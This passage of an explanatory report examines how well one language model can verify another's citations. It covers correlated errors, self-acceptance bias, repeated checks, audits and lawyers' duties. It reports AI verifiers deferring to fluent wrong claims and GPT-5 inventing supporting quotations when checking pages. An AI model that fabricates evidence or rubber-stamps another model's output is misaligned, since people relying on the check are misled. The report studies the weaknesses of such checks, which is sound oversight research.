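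If the system sends the outside verifier's objections back to the generator and revises the text until it passes, that verifier becomes part of the loop, and its approval loses value in the same way as the first verifier's. Claims that fail the final check should go to a person instead. Even then, the outside verifier adds less protection the more often it accepts the same bad citations as the first.

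## Why a verifier accepts the generator's errors

Two verifiers that each miss a fifth of the bad citations may miss completely different ones or exactly the same ones. A generator and its verifier may likewise make different errors or the same ones. A shared error is a mistake that the generator makes and the verifier accepts because both err in the same way. It is worse than an ordinary miss because a similar model checking the citation again will probably miss it too.

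### Four routes to the same mistake

Take again the invented trial that gave 5 mg of drug A to patients aged 75 or younger and 2.5 mg to older ones. A generator cites it for the claim that 5 mg reduced strokes in adults over 75. The verifier might accept this for any of four reasons:

- Both models learned from similar training data that everyone takes 5 mg, and the verifier fills a gap in the passage from memory.
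- Both use the same search index, which returns the paragraph about strokes to each of them but not the one about doses.
- Both read the right paragraph and attach the dose in one sentence to the age group in the next.
- The verifier has nothing in memory about the dose, but the claim is fluent and precise, so it defers to it.

A deferential verifier would accept anyone's mistakes, so deference is not strictly an error it shares with the generator. A reader who relies on the check cannot tell whether a mistake got through because of deference or because of a shared error.

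Two models rarely invent the same reference. Naser compared the titles that different models cited and found that 95.6% of those cited by three or more models matched a real record, compared with only 16.5% of those cited by a single model. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models seldom reproduced fabricated references already circulating in the literature and generally invented different ones. But a model may still accept a fabricated reference that it would not have invented itself.

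A verifier can defer strongly to the generator. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected about 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other model.

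A citation may make a claim more persuasive. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports that attaching a genuine citation to a true claim made six of seven models hallucinate more often in their answers, by up to 15.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini. The test did not measure how well the models checked citations, and in some conditions a fabricated citation made three of them hallucinate less.

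### Models judging their own wrong answers

The most direct evidence on shared errors comes from medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models, with at most about eight billion parameters, answer questions from five datasets of radiology, pathology and other medical images. The researchers then gave the image, the question and the proposed answer to a fresh session of the same model, which had to label the answer correct or incorrect.

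On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4 to 92% for HuatuoGPT, a medical model. Of all verdicts, 48.5% were wrong.

A verifier that accepts almost anything would also produce these figures, so they alone do not show that the errors are shared. The researchers therefore had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, without telling them which model had written it. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then estimated how much a verifier's odds of accepting an error rose when it had written the error itself, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept.

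Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors (a hypothetical figure), its odds of accepting one are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 3.17 raises those odds to 4.76 for its own errors, so it would accept 83% of them. The last column below applies the same calculation to each model.

| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 60% of others' |
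|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 78% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 89% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 93% |

The odds ratio of 8.53 compares odds, not acceptance rates. MedGemma could not have accepted its own errors 8.5 times as often, because the starting rate was 60% and a rate cannot exceed 100%.

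Part of the effect is that models accept their own answers more often, whether right or wrong. In a second test, with 600 right and 600 wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers on average 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right ones. The difference of 7.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it varied a lot between models and was close to zero for MedGemma, which has the highest odds ratio.

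A verifier may work out its own answer and accept whatever matches, which would explain much of this. It would accept most of what it wrote earlier, right or wrong, even if it didn't recognise its own style. The experiment does not establish the cause, and the researchers mention both shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities.

### Hiding the answer

Seeing the proposed answer does not seem to be the main reason a verifier accepts errors, because hiding it helped little. The researchers had each model answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. By a stricter count, only 8.3% of 1,503 wrong answers became right on the second attempt.

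Phi-4 also accepted errors partly because it deferred to the answer it was shown. For 255 questions on which it had accepted an answer, the researchers replaced that answer with a different one and asked again. Phi-4 accepted both answers 73% of the time. When one answer was a plain yes and the other a plain no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

Feeding such verdicts back to the generator did not improve its answers. Over five rounds, the generator received the verdict and explanation and processed the image again. When the first answer was wrong, the verifier ended up accepting a wrong answer in 67% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the final answer was right in only 1.5% to 5.9%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, presumably because the generator changed some right answers that the verifier had rejected.

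### The proposed repair

MirageCheck, the proposed fix, applies only to answers the verifier has accepted. For example, a model might say that a scan shows fluid in the left lung.

1. A fresh session answers the question without seeing "left" and proposes a rival, such as "right". The model then turns the disagreement into a neutral question, "On which side is the fluid?"
2. Another session sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
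3. A last session receives the written observation and the two answers in random order, without the image or any sign of which answer came first. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

The rival answer determines what to look for but does not count as a vote. This matters because nine plain votes by the same model helped little. With roughly equal numbers of model calls, majority voting accepted 76% of the wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%.

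In the main test, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from about 71% to between 40% and 45% (the paper's tables by dataset and by model give different averages). The verifier also rejected more right answers. On the PMC-VQA dataset, it accepted 40% of wrong answers, down from 72%, but rejected 31% of right ones, up from 15%. The procedure needs about nine model calls per answer. In the five-round loop, it kept accuracy at 41.3%, so it prevented the decline but didn't correct many answers.

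To check a citation this way, one session would be given the source but not the claim, and would answer a question such as "What dose did patients over 75 receive?" Another session would then compare that answer with the claim. Nobody appears to have tested this on citations, but it resembles RARR's use of neutral search questions.

### What changes when the verifier must quote

A simpler safeguard is to make the verifier quote the words that support the claim. A program has to confirm that the quotation is in the source, because a verifier can invent one, as GPT-5 did for some of Verma's wrong pages. With that condition, the four routes should respond differently:

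| Source of the error | Effect of a checked quotation |
|---|---|
| False belief | Mostly disappears, because the program will not find remembered words in the source. The verifier can still read its belief into a vague sentence. |
| Same search index | Remains. The quotation is genuine, but neither model has seen the paragraph that contradicts the claim. |
| Same misreading | Remains, but a person can find it by comparing the quotation with the claim. |
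| Deference | Shrinks, because the verifier has to find something to quote. It may settle for a sentence on the same topic. |

This is reasoning, not a measured result, but one of the image experiments suggests that evidence alone will not end misreading. Jin, Zhao and colleagues asked five models to judge statements about whether the centre of an annotated region lay left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt supplied the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it supplied a true coordinate on the wrong axis.

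Even with the decisive coordinate, the models often drew the wrong conclusion, though larger models would probably do better on such an easy inference. The result for the wrong axis is a reason to give a verifier the passage that decides the point, not just more of the source.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

Using another company's model removes only some shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the average was 42%, where random choice would give 13%.

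Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after allowing for those similarities. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting. People who make mistakes on these questions would also agree more often than chance. For verification, the reason models agree matters less than the effect of their agreement. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers shared with the grader counted as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company.

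The 60% agreement rate applies only to questions that both models get wrong, not to all of the generator's errors. If a generator gets 100 questions wrong and a second model gets 40 of those wrong too, they give the same wrong answer on 24. The second model would have answered the other 76 differently.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in its default reply and in 15 further samples. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones did not.

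Asking the same model repeatedly cannot expose a self-consistent error, because the answer never changes. A detector that looks for variation between samples did about as well as guessing on these errors, and sometimes worse. However, when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This count is stricter than Kim's because the second model must make the same error every time. It also includes the many questions the second model answers correctly, which Kim's figure leaves out.

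Allowing a model to abstain may also help. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models compared job candidates. When they had to choose one, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same wrong choice in over 75% of the cases where two of them erred, compared with 50% expected by chance. When models could abstain, their agreement on errors fell below the 33% expected by chance. A citation verifier that can answer "undecided" might share fewer mistakes with the generator, although comparing job candidates is a very different task from checking citations.

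### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

A verifier can also become less useful when only the generator improves. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judged solutions by all 15. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

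The two Qwen models come from the same company, so shared errors may explain some of that drop. Shared errors probably don't explain all of it, because catch rates fell as generators got stronger in all three subjects and for nearly every verifier. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason from it consistently, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong.

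GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed as the generators improved, because both verifiers missed more errors. Zhou and colleagues also mention a parallel study by Lu and others, which found that verification works particularly well when the verifier and generator come from different model families.

If citations follow the same pattern, catch rates measured on older generators will overestimate the share of errors a verifier catches from newer ones. An invented case or a paper on the wrong disease is a surface error. A strong generator's errors are more like citing a real trial of the right drug for the wrong age group in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

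### Disagreement as a warning

A second model's disagreement is nevertheless informative. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured it without asking for a verdict. The second model reads the first model's answer, and the program records the probability that it gives to each token. They combine these probabilities into a score called cross-model perplexity:

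CMP = exp[−(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>*T*</sub>) / *T*]

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*T*</sub> are their probabilities. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 1.25 and 0.01 gives 100. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B's output stated that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, so the score was high.

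The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the score separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. The second model did not have to be stronger, and some of the best results came from pairs of models of equal size from different families.

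The signal failed when both models were missing the same knowledge. On Mistral 7B's answers to one set of trivia questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the second model, its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers. All the models tested had eight billion parameters or fewer.

How one consults the second model also matters. On MMLU, asking it whether the answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers gave 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on school mathematics problems. In the image experiments, a fresh answer from the same model usually repeated the error, so a fresh answer seems much more useful when it comes from a different model.

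This favours using a second model to flag citations, since its disagreement gives a person good reason to open the source. Certifying a citation relies on the two models agreeing, which could result from a shared error. AICET found a similar asymmetry when it used panels of judges to estimate the quality of a model's feedback. Majority voting reduced the largest error in those estimates only from 17.6% to 14.8%, but rejecting feedback when at least four of 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%.

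### How far this carries over to citations

A brief search found no experiment in which several models check both their own citations and one another's. The closest is probably *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which five verifiers checked the same cited answers about scientific literature. The answers came from open models in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families. Depending on the verifier, about 3% to 18% of the citations counted as unsupported.

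The verifiers also flagged different citations. Among three of them, each pair's agreement on what to flag was between 0.27 and 0.30. Agreement here is twice the number of citations both verifiers flagged, divided by the total number of flags they raised. If each flagged ten citations and three were the same, agreement would be 0.30.

Low agreement between the verifiers does not show that their errors are independent, because many of the flags were false alarms, and verifiers can disagree about those while accepting the same bad citations. On a separate set of claims with human labels, GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsupported claims but also flagged 54% of the supported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small specialised model, caught 54% of the unsupported claims and flagged 10% of the supported ones. The comparison also kept the answers fixed and changed only the verifier, so it does not show whether a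 model accepts its own citations more readily than another model's. GPT-4 agreed with doctors at similar rates on its own citations and on Claude's, and Llama-3-8B did poorly on its own statements in VeriCite, but neither result settles that question.

The case for shared errors in citation checking therefore rests on related tasks, whose error rates should not be applied to citations. The image models are small and did particularly badly on medical images. In a side comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones. Text is probably easier for current models, and in Demir and Canbaz's test on court decisions, the better models caught nearly all of the distortions.

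The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, but that depends on how the generator produced the citation. If the generator wrote it from memory and the verifier fetches the source, the verifier has evidence that the generator lacked. The leaderboard studies are less relevant to this case because they tested models without giving them a source. If the generator misread a retrieved passage and the same model checks the claim against that passage, it repeats the same task, much as in the image experiments.

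Many search-based assistants work in the second way. Replacing the verifier with a model from another family should catch some of the misreadings, but the new verifier will not detect a missing paragraph if it receives the same passages. Finding that paragraph requires a separate search of the source.

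## What one or several passed checks are worth

The probability that a citation is bad even though it passed a check depends on the verifier's catch rate, how many citations were bad to begin with, and how many sound ones the verifier flagged. A lawyer therefore can't work it out from the catch rate alone.

### What one check leaves behind

Let *q* be the share of citations that are bad, *c* the verifier's catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. Out of all citations, a share *q*(1 − *c*) is bad and passes, and a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) is sound and passes. The bad share of the citations that pass is therefore:

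*q*(1 − *c*) / [*q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a document has 100 pinpoint citations, five of them to the wrong page, and GPT-5.4 checks them with extended reasoning. In Verma's test on court opinions, it caught 59.8% of wrong pages and flagged 13.1% of sound citations. On average, it would produce this result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
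| Sound | 12.4 | 82.6 | 95 |
| All | 15.4 | 84.6 | 100 |

Of about 15 flags, three are correct. Among the citations that pass, 2.4% are still bad, so the check roughly halves the original 5%. If misses are independent, the verifier catches all five wrong pages only 7.6% of the time (0.598⁵). The number of wrong pages, five, is an assumption. If 1% of the citations were bad at the start, 0.5% of those that pass would be bad, and if 20% were bad at the start, 10% would be.

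Misses may also cluster within a document. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this kind of clustering in rule-based programs that mark mathematics answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each question eight times, and the correlation between a program's errors on those eight answers was 0.53. Part of this correlation may exist because some questions are harder to mark than others. The correlation for citations is unknown. If it were 0.3, a standard model of clustered errors (the beta-binomial) would put the chance of catching all five wrong pages at 24%, up from 7.6%, and the chance of missing all five at 9%, up from 1%. The average number missed would still be two.

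According to *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on building reliable systems from unreliable models, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's. Here the factor is (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*), or 0.869/0.402 = 2.16, so a pass raises the odds that a citation is sound from 19 to 1 to about 41 to 1. Applying the formula to Verma's results for other models, again with five wrong pages in 100, gives the following.

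| Verifier | Factor | Flags | Wrong pages passed | Bad share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 2.16 | 15 | 2.0 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning, stricter prompt | 3.00 | 22 | 1.3 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.04 | 13 | 2.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.51 | 6 | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.65 | 36 | 2.0 | 3.1% |

GPT-4o passes no more wrong pages than GPT-5.4, but a pass from it is worth less because it also flags a third of the sound citations. Someone who reads every flagged citation may mind only the lost time, since the same number of wrong pages remains in the document.

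Each type of error needs its own calculation. Liu and colleagues found that 6.57% of the case citations GPT-5.1 wrote were false. If a lookup caught 99% of these and flagged 10% of the real ones, fewer than 0.1% of the citations that passed would be false. A document could therefore be almost free of invented cases and still contain nearly half of its original wrong pinpoints.

### Adding a second verifier

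Now suppose two verifiers each miss a share *m* of the bad citations, and a citation passes only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, both miss a given bad citation with probability *m*². If their misses have a correlation *r*, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

The extra term is the covariance of the two misses. Each miss is a yes-or-no event with variance *m*(1 − *m*), and the covariance is the correlation times that variance. With *m* = 0.4, roughly GPT-5.4's miss rate on wrong pages, the results are:

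| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first verifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 24% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

In the 100-citation example, adding a second verifier with GPT-5.4's error rates would reduce the share of passed citations that are bad from 2.4% to 1.1% if the two verifiers' misses are independent, and to 1.6% if the misses have a correlation of 0.3. In both cases, the number of flags would rise from 15 to about 27 if the false alarms are independent, so the lawyer would read about 12 more citations to find one more wrong page.

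The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Kim and colleagues' results on shared wrong answers give reason to expect a correlation above zero, but they don't include an estimate for citations. The correlation in the formula applies only to bad citations.

### Why later checks add less

The errors left for a third or fourth check are harder to detect than those in the first, because earlier checks have removed most of the easy ones. Suppose that, of 100 bad citations, 60 are easy to detect and 40 are hard. A verifier has a 10% chance of accepting each easy one and a 60% chance of accepting each hard one, so on average it accepts 30% in the first check. Only the citations it accepts go on to the next check, where each has the same chance of being accepted as before, independent of earlier results.

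| After check | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Share of remaining errors this check caught | Errors left if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 24 | 70% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 50% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 42% | 2.7 |

The verifier is the same at every step, but its catch rate falls from 70% to 42% because most of the remaining errors are ones it tends to miss. Someone who measured the 70% rate and assumed it would hold would expect fewer than three errors to remain after the third check, but almost nine do.

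Han (2026) generalizes this effect in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In the model, the probability *α* that one of the generator's errors gets past the verifier varies from error to error. The chance that a randomly chosen error survives *k* checks is the average of *αᵏ*, which is always at least as large as (average *α*)*ᵏ*, the chance that independence would imply. For two checks, the model gives the joint-miss formula above.

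In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong before any checks. The verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers on average and never rejects a right one. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the share of answers that are right among those that pass.

| Checks | Predicted under independence | With correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
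| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After one check the two columns agree, so testing a single check cannot reveal the problem. After five, the share of surviving answers that are wrong is about 20 times what independence predicts. This example starts with a far higher share of errors than most citation lists have. If only 5% of the citations were bad, 0.26% of those that passed five such checks would be bad, compared with 0.013% under independence. An error rate of 0.26% may be good enough for some purposes, but it would be a mistake to promise 0.013%.

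The verifier may never catch some errors, for instance because its copy of the source is missing the decisive paragraph. More checks can't remove these errors, so they limit how reliable the surviving answers can be. If they make up 10% of all errors and half of the answers start out wrong, at most 91% of the surviving answers can be right. If instead 5% of the citations start out bad, the bad share of those that survive can't fall below about 0.5%.

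Extra checks can even do harm if the verifier also rejects right answers. In another of Han's examples, it accepts right answers 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30% of the time. Among the answers that pass every check, the share that are right rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after 20. The share falls because the verifier almost always accepts a few wrong answers, and accepts hardly any right answers that reliably. By Han's formulas, only 18% of the right answers survive five checks and about 1% survive 20, so long before the 20th check, most of the work would have gone to people reading false alarms.

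Han, an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, tests the model entirely on synthetic data. The simulations generate errors according to the model's own assumptions and then recover the settings. This shows that the estimation method works if verifiers behave as the model assumes, but not whether real ones do. To Han's knowledge, nobody has measured this correlation for a real generator and verifier. The survivor effect needs much weaker assumptions. It appears whenever some errors are harder for a verifier to catch than others, although its size depends on how much they vary in difficulty.

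The model applies to repeated checks by one verifier, or by several that share weaknesses. A verifier that always returns the same verdict on the same input is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1. Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding checks of the same kind.

### Nine judges and two votes

Han cites Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) for the result that a panel of nine language models gives about two independent votes. The paper supports this for a task close to citation checking. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had labeled each pair, and Kohli took their majority choice as correct.

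Kohli converts the average correlation *r* between the errors of two judges into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Two other entailment and reasoning datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

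The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong on 37% of the pairs. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that this figure would have been about 0.02% with independent errors. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

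Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of only the best model from each developer was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. These results are less hopeful than the one for self-consistent errors, where a model from another family seldom repeated the first model's mistake.

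Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and if nine models choose the same reasonable minority reading, their answers count as nine identical mistakes. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Ten human annotators were worth four to six votes, although human votes also determined the correct answers.

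The effective number of votes describes how a majority vote behaves, and it cannot be used in the formula for joint misses because Kohli's correlations cover every kind of error, including the equivalent of false alarms. Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, finds that the share of questions that every model gets wrong limits how well any method of choosing among their answers can do. In open-ended mathematics and coding, pairwise correlations understated that share by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Anyone who uses three or more verifiers should therefore directly count the bad citations that get past all of them.

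Adding a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to score work against a rubric. The language models also made nearly all of one such model's confident errors, and chaining the two kinds of judge helped little.

### Which errors to test a verifier on

All of these calculations need a catch rate that applies to the citations being checked. Most published rates come from injected errors, which researchers make by altering sound citations. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of tests for detecting hallucinations, distinguishes natural errors, errors that researchers provoke under arranged conditions, and synthetic errors. It treats a score as a property of the detector and the test together, so a verifier that catches 90% of one kind of error may catch a quite different share of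 another.

Injected errors are useful because the researcher knows where they are and can make enough of each type to compare verifiers. But a randomly changed page number is an error that no writer chose, whereas a generator's own bad citation is plausible to the generator and may also be plausible to a similar verifier. Han therefore argues that measurements of the survivor effect must use the generator's own errors, and cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

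Verma first tried having a language model write the errors, but found that the model often altered text unrelated to the citation. A verifier could catch such an error by noticing the clumsy edit.

The mix of errors in a test also matters. Liu and colleagues altered half of their excerpts from briefs to balance the test, and about a quarter of the citations in their benchmark are bad. They say this does not reflect the real rate and that their results may not carry over to real filings. Only 42 of the benchmark's 300 model-written case summaries were correct, so there are plenty of natural errors for measuring a catch rate but very few correct summaries for measuring false alarms.

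There is also evidence that injected errors can be a good substitute for real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors, trained only on injected errors, that flag false statements in scientific peer reviews. Annotators then searched 1,161 real reviews from a 2024 machine-learning conference and found 20 genuine errors. One detector, based on Qwen3-32B, caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, that is about 250 false alarms for 20 catches. Twenty errors is also too small a sample to establish that the true catch rate is close to 100%, because a detector with a rate of 86% would catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

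A thorough test would use sound, injected and natural cases. *OptArgus* (2026) does this for a different task, which is turning word problems into mathematical optimisation models. It starts from 484 problems with verified solutions and adds errors to some of the solutions. Thirteen language models also attempt all 484 problems, and experts review the 6,292 attempts by hand. For citations, the sound set would measure false alarms, the injected set would show which types of error the verifier misses, and the natural set would show how often it misses errors in practice.

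The natural set can also be used to estimate the correlation between checks. Han's method needs only two verdicts on each of the generator's bad citations. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of them in each round and 23% in both rounds. The correlation is then (0.23 − 0.4²) / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.29. In Han's simulation with 4,000 errors, two verdicts gave an estimate of 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. Finding the ceiling takes many more verdicts. With five per error, a simulation with errors that always passed looked almost the same as one in which they passed 97% of the time. The difference became clear only with 50 verdicts per error.

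Such a set goes out of date when the generator changes. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also finds that self-consistent errors are harder to detect than others and that different models make them on different prompts. Errors from last year's generator may therefore include a different share of self-consistent ones than the current generator's errors do.

### Auditing the citations that pass

The most direct way to learn how many bad citations get through is to have experts read a random sample of those that passed. This gives the residual share without any estimate of *q*, *c* or *f*. If a share *p* of the passed citations is bad, a random sample of *n* contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support the statement that fewer than 1% are bad, at 95% confidence, a clean audit has to be large enough that this probability is at most 5% when *p* is 1%:

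*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so *n* = 299

The required number rises if the experts find an error, which they may well do.

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Sample needed with no errors found | Sample needed with one error found |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% bad | 59 | 93 |
| Fewer than 1% bad | 299 | 473 |
| Fewer than 0.1% bad | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. Someone who finds an error in the first 299 citations and keeps checking more until the error rate looks low enough no longer has 95% confidence in the result. One error in 299 supports only the weaker claim that fewer than about 1.6% of citations are bad.

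Even a successful audit may allow more errors than a court or hospital would accept. If 1% of passed citations are bad and the errors are spread at random, about 18% of documents with 20 passed citations contain at least one bad one. That share falls to 2% at an error rate of 0.1% and rises to 38% at the 2.4% rate in the pinpoint example.

The smaller audit is feasible. The clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact took about 2.4 minutes per label. At that speed, one expert could audit 299 citations in about 12 hours and 2,995 in about 120. Reading a cited article or court decision may well take longer, and having three experts judge every citation would triple the time.

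Experts make mistakes too, and those who checked medical citations often disagreed. If an expert overlooks one bad citation in five, an audit that finds no bad citations must cover 373 citations instead of 299 to support the 1% claim. If experts disagree about what counts as support, the auditors have to state whose definition they used, because a larger sample does not resolve that disagreement.

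The sample should also come from many documents. Errors in one brief may have a common cause, such as a case that the generator misunderstood and cited several times. For answers to a single question, Xin uses the same effective-number formula as Kohli, and it also applies here. If the errors within a document had a correlation of only 0.1, 20 citations from one brief would be worth about seven independent ones, and 299 citations from 15 briefs would be worth about 100. Taking one citation from each of 299 briefs avoids the problem.

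A clean audit result depends on both the generator and the verifier. If the generator made only one mistake in 1,000 citations, a verifier that accepted everything would pass the 1% test. To find out whether the verifier helps catch bad citations, the experts also have to read a sample of the flagged citations and compare the share of bad ones with the share among accepted citations. If the firm or hospital switches to another generator, the audit no longer applies, even if the verifier stays the same.

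## Who answers for a checked citation in court and in the clinic

If a verifier passes a bad citation, the person who relied on the citation is usually responsible for the mistake. American courts have spelled this out for lawyers in some detail. The rules for doctors are looser, and the main federal guidance on decision software is written for the companies that make it.

### The duties of American lawyers

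The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind a lawyer only in the version that the lawyer's state has adopted. According to Verma, the duty to verify support before filing comes from Rule 1.1, which requires competence, and Rule 3.3, which forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and requires the lawyer to correct one already made. A lawyer who honestly trusted a verifier's approval has probably not made a false statement knowingly, but trusting it blindly can still breach Rule 1.1, and a lawyer who learns of the error must correct it.

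Federal Rule 11 binds anyone who signs a paper in a federal civil case, including people without a lawyer. It requires an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, which could in principle include running software. Judges have been stricter about citations. In *Benjamin v. Costco* (2025), a federal judge in New York reasoned that a lawyer who submits fake cases clearly has not read them and so has violated the rule.

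The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is not binding, that how much a lawyer should check generative AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to read every contract in a larger set. This is close to auditing a sample of the citations that a verifier passes. For court papers, however, the committee expects lawyers to review the output, including the citations, before filing.

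Two large states have since made binding rules. New York's Part 161 took effect on 1 June 2026 (LexBlog, 2026). Lawyers there may use AI without disclosing it, but they must independently verify that a filing contains no fabricated cases, statutes or citations. A lawyer might argue that checking citations with a second AI tool from another company counts as independent verification.

That argument will be harder to make in California. The bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) records that the governor signed a new statute on lawyers' use of AI, and that it became law on 30 September 2026. Most California statutes take effect the following January. This one has two standards:

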